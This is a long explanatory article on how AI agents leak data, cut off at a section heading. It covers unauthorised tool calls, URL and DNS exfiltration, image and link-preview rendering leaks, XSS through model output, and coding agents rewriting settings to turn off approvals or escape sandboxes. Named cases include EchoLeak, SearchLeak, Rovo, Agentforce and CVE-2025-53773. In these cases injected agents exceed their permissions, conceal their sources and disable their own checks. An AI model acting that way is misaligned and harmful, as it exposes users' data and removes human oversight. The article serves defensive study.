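The term confused deputy comes from a 1988 article by Norm Hardy. His example was a compiler that had permission to write to a system directory so that it could record usage statistics. Users could name a file for its debugging output, and one of them named the billing file in that directory. The operating system let the compiler overwrite the bills because the compiler was allowed to write there. Nothing checked whether the user who supplied the file name was also allowed to write to that file.

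An agent that emails a budget to a stranger makes the same mistake as the classic confused deputy, but with an email address. Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) point out in *Silent Egress* that in the classic case it is unclear whom the deputy is serving, while with an agent it is unclear what the user wanted.

In June 2026 Mellafe Zuvic examined whether common software for building agents guards against this. The study distinguishes capability gating, which decides which tools an agent has, from per-call authorisation, which decides whether a particular call may go ahead with the values it contains. It covered the public code of two general frameworks, LangChain (with its companion LangGraph) and LlamaIndex, and of a toolkit that connects agents to the payment company Stripe.

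| Software | Main checks before a tool runs, by default | What happened to an unauthorised payout call |
|---|---|---|
| LangChain and LangGraph | The tool exists and the arguments usually have to fit its format | LangChain ran it; LangGraph had a code review only |
| LlamaIndex | The tool exists | LlamaIndex ran it in a companion test |
| Stripe Agent Toolkit | The action is on a fixed list and the access key covers it | Code review only |

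In the LangChain test, the call changed a merchant's payout account to the attacker's. The merchant system was a mock-up, and Mellafe Zuvic wrote the call in advance to stand in for the output of a compromised model. The test therefore shows what the framework does after an attacker has fooled the model, but not how often attackers succeed. In a separate payment simulation, GPT-4o mini and GLM-4.5 Air each attempted an unauthorised payout in all ten trials after receiving text that looked like a routine update from a finance department.

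The frameworks leave authorisation to the developer, who can add a check or an approval step, so this is not a bug in the usual sense, and the study claims no CVE entries. But a developer who has chosen the tools carefully may wrongly think the job is finished. Giving an agent a refund tool means that it may issue refunds in some cases. By default, these frameworks also let the model decide whether a particular refund is allowed, given its amount, account and date.

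Mellafe Zuvic's own control, ScopeGate, sits between the model and the tools. It checks that the operator's policy covers the tool, that restricted values such as account numbers are on an approved list, that any amount is a real number within a limit, and that a payment has a key to prevent accidental repeats. If an error occurs, it refuses the call. ScopeGate blocked the payout call that LangChain had run. It also blocked 48 prepared variations and all 29 unauthorised calls from a model that saw the reason for each refusal and tried again, and it allowed ten harmless calls. An early version let through an amount recorded as "not a number", because a computer never treats that value as larger than the limit.

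The approved list has to come from somewhere the model can't influence. If the office assistant can add contacts to the address book, a list based on the address book is useless. Lists suit some tools better than others. A merchant has only a few payout accounts, but an office assistant writes to new people every week. Even a message to an approved colleague can contain something that colleague shouldn't see.

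### What an outgoing request gives away

Sending an email moves data to another computer. A request that seems only to read something does too, because it has to specify what the other computer should return.

OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains that a website receives the full address a visitor requests and often logs it. If a manipulated agent adds an employee's name to the address of an attacker's page, the attacker can read the name in the log, even if the page doesn't exist. The request may also happen in the background, without the user seeing it.

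A web search sends the search words to whoever runs the search service. A domain-name lookup can also carry data. Before a program connects to a site, it looks up the site's numerical address in the domain name system (DNS), and the lookup can reach a server that the domain's owner controls. If the name contains private text, an attacker who owns the domain can receive that text even if a firewall then blocks the connection.

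Many legitimate requests also disclose personal information. In an example from an OpenAI help page, a useful link to a car search reveals to the search service that the user lives in London. A rule against sending any personal information would block a lot of ordinary work.

Lan and colleagues measured how visible such leaks are to the user. They asked an agent running a small model, Qwen2.5 7B, to summarise a web page with an injection in its title, description, body or link text. The agent's context already contained a secret. In 423 of 480 runs (88%), the agent sent data to the researchers' server. Its final answer looked harmless in 95% of those cases, so a filter that checks only the final answer would have missed nearly every leak. In 120 runs with clean pages, the agent never contacted that server.

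The experiment favoured the attacker. The agent didn't have to look for the secret, its system prompt contained no security rules, and the model is weak by late 2026 standards. The 88% figure therefore doesn't apply to current products. A comparison of defences, with 30 runs each, is more useful than that figure.

| Defence | Runs in which data got out |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Tags marking the page as untrusted | 100% |
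| Security rules in the system prompt | 67% |
| Tags and security rules | 57% |
| List of permitted domains | 0% |

When the program allowed requests only to listed domains, the agent tried to send data in every run and the program blocked every attempt. Lan and colleagues also report that no data got out with filters that search addresses for secrets, but those results are harder to interpret. With a filter for random-looking text, the agent made no attempts. They suggest that the monitoring led the model to avoid such text, but a filter outside the model can't change what the model writes unless the model receives information about it, so something else probably differed between the runs. Content filters are also easier to avoid than a domain list, because a short fragment of a secret looks like any other value. When the injection told the agent to split the secret across several requests,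 data got out in 77% of runs.

The domain list worked because the attacker's domain was not on it. Willison's *45 posts tagged "exfiltration-attacks"* describes products where the attacker could use a permitted domain. Claude Cowork, an Anthropic agent, could contact Anthropic's servers, and in January 2026 the security company PromptArmor showed that an attacker with an account there could receive the user's files. The default list of permitted domains in Antigravity, Google's coding tool, included a public service that records incoming requests for anyone who signs up. Some reputable sites redirect requests to other sites, so checking only the first domain misses the real destination. Before adding a domain, an administrator has to determine whether outsiders can receive data there, which is much harder than judging whether the company behind it is respectable.

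### Atlassian Rovo

Rovo is an assistant for Atlassian's workplace products, including Jira, which tracks tasks, and Confluence, which stores company documents. PromptArmor's *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls* describes a case in which an employee uploaded a guide found online and asked Rovo to organise some Jira tickets. Hidden text in the guide led Rovo to add the contents of tickets and documents to a web address on the attacker's site and open it. Rovo didn't ask for approval, and the chat afterwards showed only the suggested ticket changes.

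The sink was Rovo's tool for opening web pages, which accepted addresses that the model had composed. An administrator could turn off web search for the whole company, but the attack still worked because this removed only the search tool, not the page-opening tool. PromptArmor reported the problem on 23 May 2026 and published it after more than two months of follow-ups, when Rovo was still vulnerable. A sensible fix would make the switch remove both tools and, when search is on, stop Rovo from opening addresses that the model has composed.

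Atlassian did fix another Rovo flaw, RovoBlast, which Varonis made public in August. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Researchers Uncover RovoBlast Vulnerability in Atlassian AI Assistant* that the attack began with a link that filled in the user's prompt, as in Varonis' earlier Reprompt attack on Copilot. The sink was Rovo's research agent, which could browse any website. In a single run, it could collect internal documents, rework them and post the result outside the company, and this looked like ordinary research in the activity log. Companies can't fully remove Rovo from Atlassian's products, so Varonis advises them to disable browsing agents they don't need and to keep legal, personnel and financial documents out of Rovo's reach.

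### Salesforce Agentforce

Agentforce is Salesforce's platform for agents that work with customer records. Many companies that use Salesforce have a public web form for potential customers, and whatever a visitor types goes straight into the customer database. *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk* (Poireault, 2026) describes how the security company Zenity used this form as the entry point for an attack called SalesBleed. When an agent later processed the record during normal work, instructions hidden in the record made it look up company names and deal sizes. The data left through DNS, which bypassed Trusted URLs, Salesforce's control on outgoing links.

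Salesforce had introduced Trusted URLs after ForcedLeak, a 2025 attack through the same form. According to Willison, Salesforce's list of permitted image sources had still included an expired domain, which the ForcedLeak researchers registered. In April 2026 a third company, Capsule Security, reported that attackers could use public forms to extract data from Agentforce and Microsoft's Copilot Studio. Salesforce and Microsoft released patches, according to the OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks in Microsoft and Salesforce AI* (2026).

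Zenity reported SalesBleed in June, and Salesforce completed the fix on 18 August by repairing the link control. Companies can hardly close the form, since it exists to let strangers write to them, but they can limit which records an agent may look up while handling a stranger's submission. That limit would also help against the next way around the link control.

Besides leaking data, SalesBleed could make Agentforce post phishing messages in Slack, a workplace chat service, according to the Japanese news report *Salesforce Agentforceの「SalesBleed」脆弱性* (三村, 2026). Employees would probably trust a message from their own company's agent more than one from a stranger. A phishing message usually needs a link, which may be why one repair fixed both the data leak and the phishing.

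### Claude's web_fetch tool

Anthropic anticipated leaks through web addresses when it designed web_fetch, the tool that Claude's chat product uses to open pages. The chat has private data, including memories of earlier conversations. The main rule was that Claude could open only exact addresses that the user had typed or a web search had returned. The program enforced this rule, so an address composed by the model would fail even if an attacker had completely fooled the model.

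Willison (2026) describes the gap that Ayush Paul found in July, which was that Claude could also open links on pages it had already fetched. Paul built a site where each page offered a choice of further links and gave a false reason why an AI assistant had to follow them to identify its user. The tool allowed each request because the link was on a page Claude had already fetched, but the order in which Claude chose the links revealed the user's name, home city and employer. The site showed these pages only to visitors that identified themselves as Claude.

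A little arithmetic shows what such a channel can carry. If each request picks one of k prepared addresses, then n requests carry at most

n × log₂ k bits

With 36 addresses, one for each letter and digit, each request can leak one character, or about 5.2 bits. Leaking a ten-letter surname takes ten requests, while a 20,000-character contract takes 20,000. A cap on the number of requests therefore protects long documents well but does little for short secrets. The developer version of web_fetch has an optional cap, but Anthropic's documentation listed no default. The documentation also stated that Claude could follow links from fetched pages and warned of a remaining risk.

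Anthropic fixed the chat product by removing Claude's ability to open links that appear only on pages it has fetched. The company paid Paul no reward, because it had already found the problem internally. The fix makes research less convenient, since Claude can no longer simply follow a reference from one article to the next.

### OpenAI's Safe Url check

OpenAI has a different rule for ChatGPT, called Safe Url. An address that was public before a conversation is unlikely to contain anything from it. OpenAI runs a crawler that records public addresses and has no access to users' chats or accounts. When ChatGPT is about to open an address on its own, the program looks for that exact address in the crawler's index. If the address is there, ChatGPT opens it. Otherwise, the program either tells ChatGPT to try another site or warns the user that the link may contain information from the conversation.

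This avoids the main weakness of domain lists, because when an attacker adds text to a respectable site's address, the new address isn't in the index. It also lets ChatGPT visit obscure pages without a warning if the crawler has found them. The check covers pages and bookmarks that the agent opens in Atlas, as well as searches and page visits in ChatGPT's Deep Research mode. OpenAI says most of the attacks it knows of fail before this check because the model refuses, and Safe Url is meant to stop the rest.

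An attacker can still get small amounts of data past it. Johann Rehberger, who found the ChatGPT memory flaw, explains in Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper* that the choice of which indexed page to open conveys information, as Paul's links did. OpenAI acknowledges this in its technical paper. Rehberger suggests preventing the agent from opening the same address twice in a session, which would make it harder to send repeated characters.

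The check has also had gaps in coverage. Rehberger reported leaks through addresses to OpenAI in early 2023, and OpenAI added a first version of the check that December. He later found ways around it, and the macOS and iOS apps lacked it. OpenAI strengthened the check around August 2025, but Rehberger warns that it protects only the products whose teams remember to use it. Some websites also ask OpenAI not to catalogue them, and ChatGPT asks for confirmation before opening any of their links.

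Safe Url controls only what information a URL reveals. The page at a public URL can still contain an injection, and the check does not stop an agent from emailing the wrong person.

### Asking a person first

Asking the user to approve an action can catch errors that no list covers, because only the user knows whether the budget was meant for that address. Approval works best for actions that are rare and easy to understand, such as a payment or a first message to a new recipient. It would have given the Rovo user a chance to notice that company documents were going to an unfamiliar site.

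Approval protects users less the more often they have to give it. Suppose the office assistant makes 40 outgoing requests on each of 250 working days, and one request in the year is malicious. The user would have to approve 9,999 harmless requests and still read the malicious one carefully. If only new recipients and unknown sites need approval, perhaps twice a day, the user sees 500 requests a year. One reason OpenAI gives for avoiding strict domain lists is that frequent false alarms can train people to click through without thinking. Lan and colleagues add that approving every request would remove much of the benefit of having an agent. Neither publication measures how often people approve a malicious request, so the size of the effect is unknown.

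Users also need to understand what they are approving. Lan and colleagues doubt that most people could judge a request that is presented as a connection test. Safe Url's confirmation prompt shows the information that would be sent, which is easier to judge than a technical description. As with new memories, the program should show the full recipient and message from the actual call, not the model's summary. Cursor's dialog in the tool-poisoning experiment did not meet this standard because it left out the stolen keys.

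Some leaks don't show up in any single request. If Claude had asked before opening each of Paul's links, the user would have seen a series of nearly identical addresses, each harmless on its own. A request to approve the whole task, with a list of the sites involved, might have looked more suspicious.

Designers try to limit approval requests by exempting actions that seem safe, but they sometimes exempt an unsafe one. Microsoft's Copilot Cowork could email the user's own inbox without approval, which seems safe because the recipient is the person who would have approved the message. In May 2026, Willison described an attack that used such an email to leak data. The email contained images from an outside site, and when the user opened it, the mail program requested the images from addresses that contained the data.

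## Rendering: how displaying an answer can send data out

An agent with no tool for sending data can still leak it through the answers it shows its user. Many chat windows display an answer as part of a web page, and web pages load pictures from other computers. When the model includes a picture's address in its answer, any data it put in that address goes to the computer that hosts the picture.

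### What a chat window does with an answer

Most assistants write their answers in Markdown, a simple notation in which, for example, asterisks around a word make it bold. Some also write HTML, the language of web pages. The chat window typically handles the text like this:

1. The program converts the Markdown into HTML.
2. The browser builds the page from the HTML.
3. Where the HTML names an image, the browser requests the image from the given address without waiting for the user.
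4. The server at that address receives the full address, as it does when an agent opens a page.

In a chat window, the model may have followed a stranger's instructions when it wrote the address that the browser contacts in step 3, whereas on an ordinary website the developers control which addresses the browser contacts.

Suppose the office assistant can read mail and answer questions, but can't send email or open web pages. A stranger's email gets it to end a summary with a picture whose address contains the total of the March budget. When the summary appears, the user's browser requests the picture from the stranger's server, and the request includes the total. A check on tool calls wouldn't help, because sending the data takes no tool call. The user may not notice, either. In a demonstration by the security company Checkmarx, the browser sent the request even though no picture appeared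 in the chat.

A clickable link can send out the same data, but only if the user clicks it. Microsoft (2025) lists images, links and tool calls among the ways data has left AI products. It describes data theft as one of the most widely reported effects of indirect prompt injection.

### EchoLeak, from the email to the fix

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their mail, files and chats. Outsiders can't use it, but they can email the employees who do. In January 2025 the security company Aim Security reported to Microsoft that a single email from an outsider could steal data. *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) gives the researchers' own account.

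The attack was zero-click in that the victim didn't have to open the email, but it did require them to ask Copilot a question, which could be about something else, and Copilot to retrieve the email while answering. To make retrieval more likely, the researchers wrote a long email with sections on many common office subjects, so that one passage was likely to resemble whatever the employee asked. Ravia reports that Copilot retrieved it for questions on various topics, but gives no success rate.

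Once in the context, the email made Copilot pick out the most sensitive information it could see and put it into a web address in the answer. Four protections should have prevented this or exposed it:

- A classifier screened incoming text for injections. The email read like instructions to the employee and never mentioned AI, so the classifier let it through.
- A filter removed outside links and images from Copilot's answers. Markdown has several notations for these, and the filter missed some of them.
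- A content security policy (CSP) limited where images could come from. A CSP is a set of rules that a website sends to the browser along with a page, and it can list the domains from which the page may load images, scripts and other content. The attacker's domain wasn't on the list, but a permitted Microsoft Teams service would fetch any address on request. The browser asked Teams for the picture, and Teams passed the request, with the data in it, to the attacker's server.
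- Copilot can name the documents behind an answer. The email asked its reader not to mention it, and Copilot complied.

The researchers had built weaker versions earlier. The first used a link that the victim had to click. Another relayed the image through SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing service, and required the victim to accept an invitation to an unknown site.

Ravia considers the central failure to be what Aim Security calls an "LLM scope violation", in which text from outside the organisation made the model use data from inside it. Closing the image route stops the attacker from receiving the data that way, but it doesn't fix this failure, and a manipulated Copilot could still give its user a false answer.

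Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, so customers had nothing to install, and disclosed it on 11 June. The official entry, as reproduced in GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), describes the flaw in one sentence as command injection that discloses information, and doesn't explain the fix. Reddy and Gujral (2025) write in *EchoLeak* that Microsoft now strips the overlooked kind of link and embedded images from incoming outside content, and that it reportedly added options to keep outside messages out of some answers.

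Microsoft rated EchoLeak's severity 9.3 out of 10, and the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5, mainly because Microsoft counted effects beyond the flawed component itself. EchoLeak showed that a stranger could take data out of a widely used product, but the entry records no known exploitation, and Ravia states that Microsoft confirmed no customers were affected.

### Which defence stops which step

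Reddy and Gujral assess eight defences against the steps of an attack like EchoLeak. A dash means they consider the defence irrelevant to that step.

| Defence | Outside text uses inside data | Classifier misses the email | Filter misses the link | Browser fetches the image | Permitted domain relays it | Data leaves without a click |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marking outside text in the prompt | Stops | Stops | – | – | – | Fails |
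| Using only internal sources by default | Stops | – | Stops | – | – | Fails |
| Restricting the format of answers | Stops | Stops | Stops | Fails | – | Fails |
| Lists of permitted or banned addresses | – | – | Stops | Fails | Stops | Stops |
| Strict CSP | – | – | – | Stops | Stops | Stops |
| Signed image proxy | – | – | – | Stops | Stops | Stops |
| Human approval for outside content | Stops | Stops | Stops | Stops | – | Stops |
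| Monitoring outgoing data | – | – | – | – | – | Fails |

A signed image proxy is a company server that fetches pictures for the user, but only from addresses that the company's software has approved with a cryptographic signature.

Apart from human approval, the only defences in the table that stop the final leak are the three that control web addresses.

Reddy and Gujral reasoned out the entries without running experiments, and some are doubtful. The first row looks too favourable, since in Lan and colleagues' experiment data got out in every run where tags marked the page as untrusted. The last column of the second row looks too harsh, since Reddy and Gujral write elsewhere that EchoLeak would have failed by design if Copilot had never used strangers' email to answer questions about internal projects. Restricting the format of answers would also stop the image fetch if the permitted format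 had no images. Microsoft already had a CSP, so the "Stops" in that row holds only if no permitted domain will relay a request.

### SearchLeak and the unfinished answer

SearchLeak, the 2026 flaw in Copilot's enterprise search, began with a link that filled in the user's prompt. The data then left through an image, as in EchoLeak.

Copilot had a safeguard that turned HTML in its answers into plain text, which the browser would display but not act on. However, the safeguard ran only when the answer was complete, and Copilot displays answers while the model is still writing them. Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) explains that during this time the browser treated the HTML as part of the page and requested the image before the safeguard ran. Varonis demonstrated the leak with the subject line of an email, which is short but can contain a security code for signing in to another service.

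The request also had to get past the CSP, which permitted Bing, Microsoft's search engine. Bing's image search fetches a picture from any address it receives, so it relayed the request, as Teams had in EchoLeak. Bing was already on the list of permitted image domains that Ravia had published a year earlier. In July 2025 Microsoft wrote that it responds to such reports by fixing the reported case and looking for variants of the flaw. In this case that search evidently missed a second relay on the same list.

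Microsoft's advisory of 4 June 2026 confirms that an outsider could obtain information through the flaw. It says Microsoft had fully fixed the flaw and knew of no exploitation. The advisory doesn't mention images or Bing, so those details depend on Varonis' account. Microsoft labelled the flaw critical but scored it 6.5 out of 10, partly because the victim has to click. The National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5, according to The Hacker News' *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Steal Emails* (2026).

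### Messages that leak when the user opens them

With Copilot Cowork, Microsoft's agent for office tasks, the leak can happen in a different program from the one where the agent runs. According to Microsoft's documentation, Cowork asks before it sends an email or a Teams message. But it did not ask when the message was to the user's own account, and users could not change this, according to PromptArmor's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files*.

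In PromptArmor's test, the user had uploaded a skill file in which five of the 81 lines were an injection, and asked Cowork to review the week's work. Cowork sent the user a Teams message containing external images, and Teams requested those images when the user opened the message. The image addresses contained download links to the user's files. Anyone with a link could download the file, so a short address could expose an entire file of any length.

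The attack worked in all five trials, though that is a small sample. Claude Opus 4.7 gave away more of the week's documents than the default setting, which switches between Opus 4.7 and a smaller, less capable model, because Opus 4.7 searched for them more thoroughly. Cowork's activity record showed that it had sent a message but not the message's contents. Users can schedule a weekly review to run unattended, so the theft could repeat every week.

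PromptArmor describes this as a design risk in the product rather than a specific bug, and cites no CVE entry or fix from Microsoft. Administrators can block downloads from selected SharePoint sites, but this also prevents employees from opening those files in Word or Excel. A narrower remedy would be to stop Teams and Outlook from loading outside images in messages that an agent has written.

### Link previews

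Messaging apps such as Slack, Discord and Telegram can show a preview of a link, with the page's title and often a picture. To get these, the app requests the page as soon as the link appears in the chat. If an agent posts its answers in such an app, a link can leak data without anyone clicking it, just as an image can.

Willison (2024), in *The dangers of AI agents unfurling hyperlinks and what to do*, credits Johann Rehberger with pointing out that programs posting to Slack can turn off link previews for their own messages. In February 2026, PromptArmor's *Data Exfil from Agents in Messaging Apps* reported that the personal agent OpenClaw was still exposed by default when used through Telegram. PromptArmor also set up a website where people could test their own combinations of agent and app. It believes many other combinations leak, but participants chose what to test and report, so the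 results don't measure how common the problem is.

PromptArmor mentions no advisory or changed default from OpenClaw or Telegram. It recommends turning off Telegram previews in OpenClaw's settings, and the test site stopped receiving data once they were off. A CSP wouldn't stop a preview that the messaging company's server fetches, because only the browser enforces the policy.

### Why a permitted domain can still leak

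Lists of permitted image domains have the same weakness as the lists for tool calls. Researchers have repeatedly found entries that pass data to outsiders.

| Product and year | Permitted domain | How an outsider could receive data | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Bard, 2023 | Google's own | Google lets anyone host small programs | Google reported a fix |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot (EchoLeak), 2025 | Microsoft Teams | A Teams service fetched outside addresses | Microsoft fixed it in May 2025 |
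| Salesforce Agentforce (ForcedLeak), 2025 | One that had expired | The researchers registered it | Salesforce corrected its list |
| Superhuman Mail, 2025 | Google Docs | Anyone can create a form that stores answers | Superhuman patched it in December 2025 |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot (SearchLeak), 2026 | Bing | Image search fetched outside addresses | Microsoft had fixed it by June 2026 |

Willison describes the attack on Bard, Google's assistant at the time, in *Hacking Google Bard*. The attack began with a document that the attacker had shared with the user. The same weakness has therefore been public since Bard first gained access to personal documents.

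PromptArmor's *Superhuman AI Exfiltrates Emails* shows that one answer containing an image address can send out the full text of several emails, or parts of more than 40. A user of the email program Superhuman Mail asked its assistant to summarise recent messages. One of them contained an injection, which worked even if the user never opened that message. The assistant put the contents of other emails into a Google Docs address and displayed it as an image. The address belonged to the attacker's Google form, so the browser submitted the form when it requested the image.

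PromptArmor reported the flaw on a Friday night, and Superhuman turned off the vulnerable features the following Monday. Superhuman Go, a related product, had loaded images even from the attacker's own domain, so Superhuman's products didn't all have the same protection.

PromptArmor later used a Google form in an attack on OpenAI's Codex, which had by then gained features for everyday office work. Its account, *Codex Exfiltrates Connector Data*, describes how an email that Codex was reviewing made it leak the contents of other emails through an image. PromptArmor reported the flaw on 21 April 2026, and OpenAI had fixed it by the time PromptArmor published a month later.

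Not every vendor has responded this way. In November 2025 Willison quoted a researcher who had reported a data leak through images in Antigravity, Google's coding tool. The researcher said Google had classed it as intended behaviour. Google did include data theft through Antigravity's browser agent in its public list of known issues, and said it was working on a fix.

### When the answer contains a program

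An image can only carry data out, but a script, a small program inside a web page, can do most of what the user can do on that site. In cross-site scripting (XSS), an old type of flaw, a website inserts someone else's text into a page unchanged, and the browser runs any script in that text as if it came from the site.

A model's answer can contain code that the page displaying it will run. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian (2026), in *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation*, describe a case from DeepSeek's chat service. A prompt had the model decode disguised text into HTML containing a script, and the chat page ran the script. The script could read the token that kept the user signed in, and anyone who steals such a token may be able to use the account. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian stress that the flaw is usually in a page that treats the model's output as its own code, rather than in the model.

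In that demonstration the prompt itself carried the attack, so an attacker would still need a way to get it into another person's session. Saved answers would be more dangerous, because a script that an agent writes into a support ticket or report could run for every colleague who opens it. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian present this as a possibility and cite no actual case. Their experiment tested a different flaw, in which a model makes a server send requests for the attacker, so it doesn't show how often XSS through model output succeeds.

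*Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (Singh, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026) links careless handling of model output to an existing category of software weakness, the failure to encode or escape output properly. Escaping is therefore the standard remedy. Escaping often did little against injected instructions in Rashidi's tests, but browsers follow fixed rules and show an escaped script as text instead of running it.

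Coding agents often answer in a terminal, the text window where programmers type commands. Terminals respond to control codes, character sequences that change the colour of text, move the cursor or erase a line. An answer containing these codes can overwrite text already on the screen, possibly including the command the agent is asking the user to approve. Some terminals also accept codes that write to the clipboard or give a link a misleading label. The agent's program should remove control codes from model output and tool results before displaying them, then add any colours itself. Log viewers that render their contents should also remove control codes first.

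### Fixes that hold when the model is fooled

Microsoft distinguishes probabilistic defences, which make an attack less likely, from deterministic ones, which guarantee that a particular attack fails. The classifier in EchoLeak was probabilistic. Rendering is well suited to deterministic defences because ordinary software displays the answer and can refuse to load something regardless of what the model has written.

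**Output sanitising** removes dangerous elements from an answer before the browser receives it. The filter in EchoLeak checked only for known notations and missed others. A safer program parses the Markdown completely, then keeps only permitted elements, such as paragraphs, lists and bold text. It has to do this for each piece of an answer as it arrives, because SearchLeak worked before the answer was complete. The simplest rule is to remove all outside images, which an assistant that summarises mail rarely needs.

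A content security policy is a second barrier against anything the sanitiser misses. Reddy and Gujral recommend blocking everything by default, permitting only the company's own domains that the page needs, and avoiding wildcards, which permit every subdomain of a site. The list of permitted image sources that Ravia published for Copilot had 29 different entries, 11 of them with wildcards. An administrator has to check whether each listed domain fetches other addresses, redirects to them, stores what visitors submit or hosts outsiders' material. The check has to be repeated when a service on the domain gains a new feature or a registration expires. Checking the exact address, as OpenAI's Safe Url does, is stricter than checking the domain.

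**Image proxies** help only if they restrict which addresses they fetch. A proxy that fetches any address hides the user's location from the attacker but still delivers the data, much as Teams and Bing did. The signed version avoids this if the software signs only addresses it knew before the model wrote the answer. In its advice on the notes and documents app Notion, PromptArmor also warns that the server supplying images must not redirect requests to other sites.

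**Switching off previews** is the equivalent for messaging apps. The agent's developer can turn them off for every message the agent posts. Alternatively, the messaging company could offer a setting for each channel, as PromptArmor would like, so that people in other channels could keep their previews.

None of these measures stops a user from clicking a harmful link, so the program should remove links to unknown sites or show the full address and ask the user before opening it. Each measure also protects only the program that applies it. Copilot Cowork's images caused harm in Teams, where a sanitiser or a CSP in Cowork's own window would have had no effect. When an agent's text goes into an email, a shared document or a support ticket, the program that displays it needs its own rule about outside images and scripts.

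## Code execution

An agent that runs code can act on a whole computer, whereas a script in a chat window is mostly limited to the website that displays it. With a shell, the program that carries out typed commands, the agent can copy files, install software and contact other machines. Removing an agent's email tool therefore achieves little if it still has a shell with network access.

Sorting commands into safe and unsafe ones is also hard. Amazon Q Developer, a coding assistant from Amazon Web Services (AWS), used to run, without asking the user, commands that search files or print text. According to the AWS security bulletin *Amazon Q Developer and Kiro* (2025), an injection in a malicious file could exploit these commands. The assistant also didn't ask before running commands that test a network connection, which could leak data through DNS lookups. AWS added a confirmation step for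 both kinds of command in July 2025.

### Three places where the code can run

| Where the code runs | What it can reach | What a successful injection gains |
|---|---|---|
| Interpreter in a hosted sandbox | Files the user uploaded, and any network or service the vendor has connected | False results, altered files and, if there is a way out, the uploaded data |
| Shell on a developer's machine | Nearly everything the developer's account can open | Source code, access keys and lasting control of the machine |
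| Agent in an automated build system | The project's files and the secrets its owner has given the job | Stolen keys and, in the worst case, altered software that reaches every user |

Suppose an employee uploads an expenses spreadsheet and asks the office assistant for the total. The assistant writes a short program, which the vendor runs on a temporary machine. Text hidden in the spreadsheet might lead to a false total. If the machine has no network connection, the program can't send the spreadsheet anywhere, but the assistant's answer could still leak it through an image. Each connected service adds to the risk. The security guide for VS Code, Microsoft's code editor, warns that agents running in the cloud can still affect any service the session can access.

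On a developer's own machine, the agent's commands normally run with the developer's permissions. Build systems, like hosted interpreters, run on temporary machines, but they often hold keys for publishing software, and a stolen key still works after the machine is gone.

### Agents that change their own settings

Coding agents often ask before running a command but not before editing a file in the open project, because editing files is their job. Project folders also contain settings, however, and some settings name commands for the editor to run. Researchers found the same pattern in several products in 2025 and 2026:

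1. The agent reads text from an outsider, for example in a source file or a bug report.
2. It follows the text and changes or creates a settings file.
3. The editor loads the new settings, either at once or the next time the developer opens the project.
4. The settings turn off the approval step or start a command.

A tool that can only write files thus becomes a way to run code.

The best-documented case is CVE-2025-53773, in GitHub Copilot. Embrace The Red's *GitHub Copilot* describes how Johann Rehberger got the agent to edit a settings file in the project, which turned off all its approval requests. The setting was experimental, but the standard version of VS Code included it. The agent could then run any command on Windows, macOS or Linux. Rehberger had it open the Calculator and later download malware that put the machine under remote control. He also argued that an injection could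 spread by copying itself into other projects on the machine, but he reported no such virus in real use.

Rehberger reported the flaw on 29 June 2025, and at least two other researchers found it independently. MITRE's *GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2025), the official CVE record, dated 12 August, rates the flaw 7.8 out of 10 for severity. It lists Visual Studio 2022 as affected and version 17.14.12 as the fix, although Rehberger demonstrated the attack in VS Code, a separate editor. An entry that the US cybersecurity agency CISA added to the record the next day lists no exploitation.

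GitHub's *Safeguarding VS Code against prompt injections* explains why the developer's review came too late. VS Code saved each edit to disk before showing the developer buttons to keep or undo it, so clicking "keep" did nothing. VS Code's designers chose to save edits immediately because the agent changes many files step by step. In a test by a GitHub researcher, text in a GitHub issue (a bug report or request, which anyone can usually post on a public project) made the agent change the command that starts an MCP server. VS Code reloaded the setting and ran the command before the researcher could respond.

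VS Code then stopped the agent from editing files outside the project folder. That rule alone would not have prevented Rehberger's attack, because the settings file was inside the folder. A preview version also asked for confirmation before the agent edited sensitive files, which addresses the attack.

Other vendors had variants of the same flaw.

| Product and disclosure | Entry point | Effect | Fix |
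|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot, CVE-2025-53773, August 2025 | Source files, web pages, issues or tool results | The agent turned off its approval step and ran commands | Visual Studio 2022 version 17.14.12, and changes to VS Code |
| Cursor, CVE-2025-54135, August 2025 | Outside text in the agent's context | The agent created a settings file for MCP servers, which led to a command running | Version 1.3.9 |
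| Kiro, AWS bulletin, October 2025 | Injected instructions, which AWS says required access to the local system | Changed settings files ran code | Version 0.1.42 asks first, in Supervised mode only |
| Claude Code, CVE-2026-25725, February 2026 | Malicious code already running in the sandbox | A new settings file ran commands outside the sandbox at the next start | Version 2.1.2 |
| Kiro, CVE-2026-10591, June 2026 | Crafted instructions from a remote attacker | The agent wrote to files that run commands when the developer opens the folder | Version 0.11 |

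Cursor and Claude Code both protected certain configuration files only if the files already existed. According to NVD's *CVE-2025-54135 Detail*, Cursor asked for approval before the agent edited some configuration files but not before it created one. Claude Code ran commands in a sandbox that made one settings file read-only. OSV's *Claude Code Has Sandbox Escape via Persistent Configuration Injection in settings.json* explains that a second settings file had no protection if it didn't exist when the sandbox started. Code inside the sandbox could create that file, and Claude Code would later run the commands in it with the user's full permissions. The official record, MITRE's *Claude Code Has Sandbox Escape via Persistent Configuration Injection in settings.json* (2026), classifies this as a trust boundary violation. To exploit the flaw, an attacker first had to get malicious code running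 in the sandbox.

AWS had to fix Kiro, its coding editor, twice. The first fix added a confirmation step for changes to the editor's and MCP settings, but only in Supervised mode, not in Autopilot, where the agent works with fewer interruptions. Ten months later, AWS's *CVE-2026-10591* (2026) reported that the agent could still write to other files that run commands, such as the file that defines a project's automatic tasks. Rehberger had pointed to the same kind of file in his 2025 account of Copilot. He had also warned that developers often use several agents in one project, so one agent can rewrite another's settings. A vendor that protects only its own product's files does not prevent this.

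### AIShellJack and later tests

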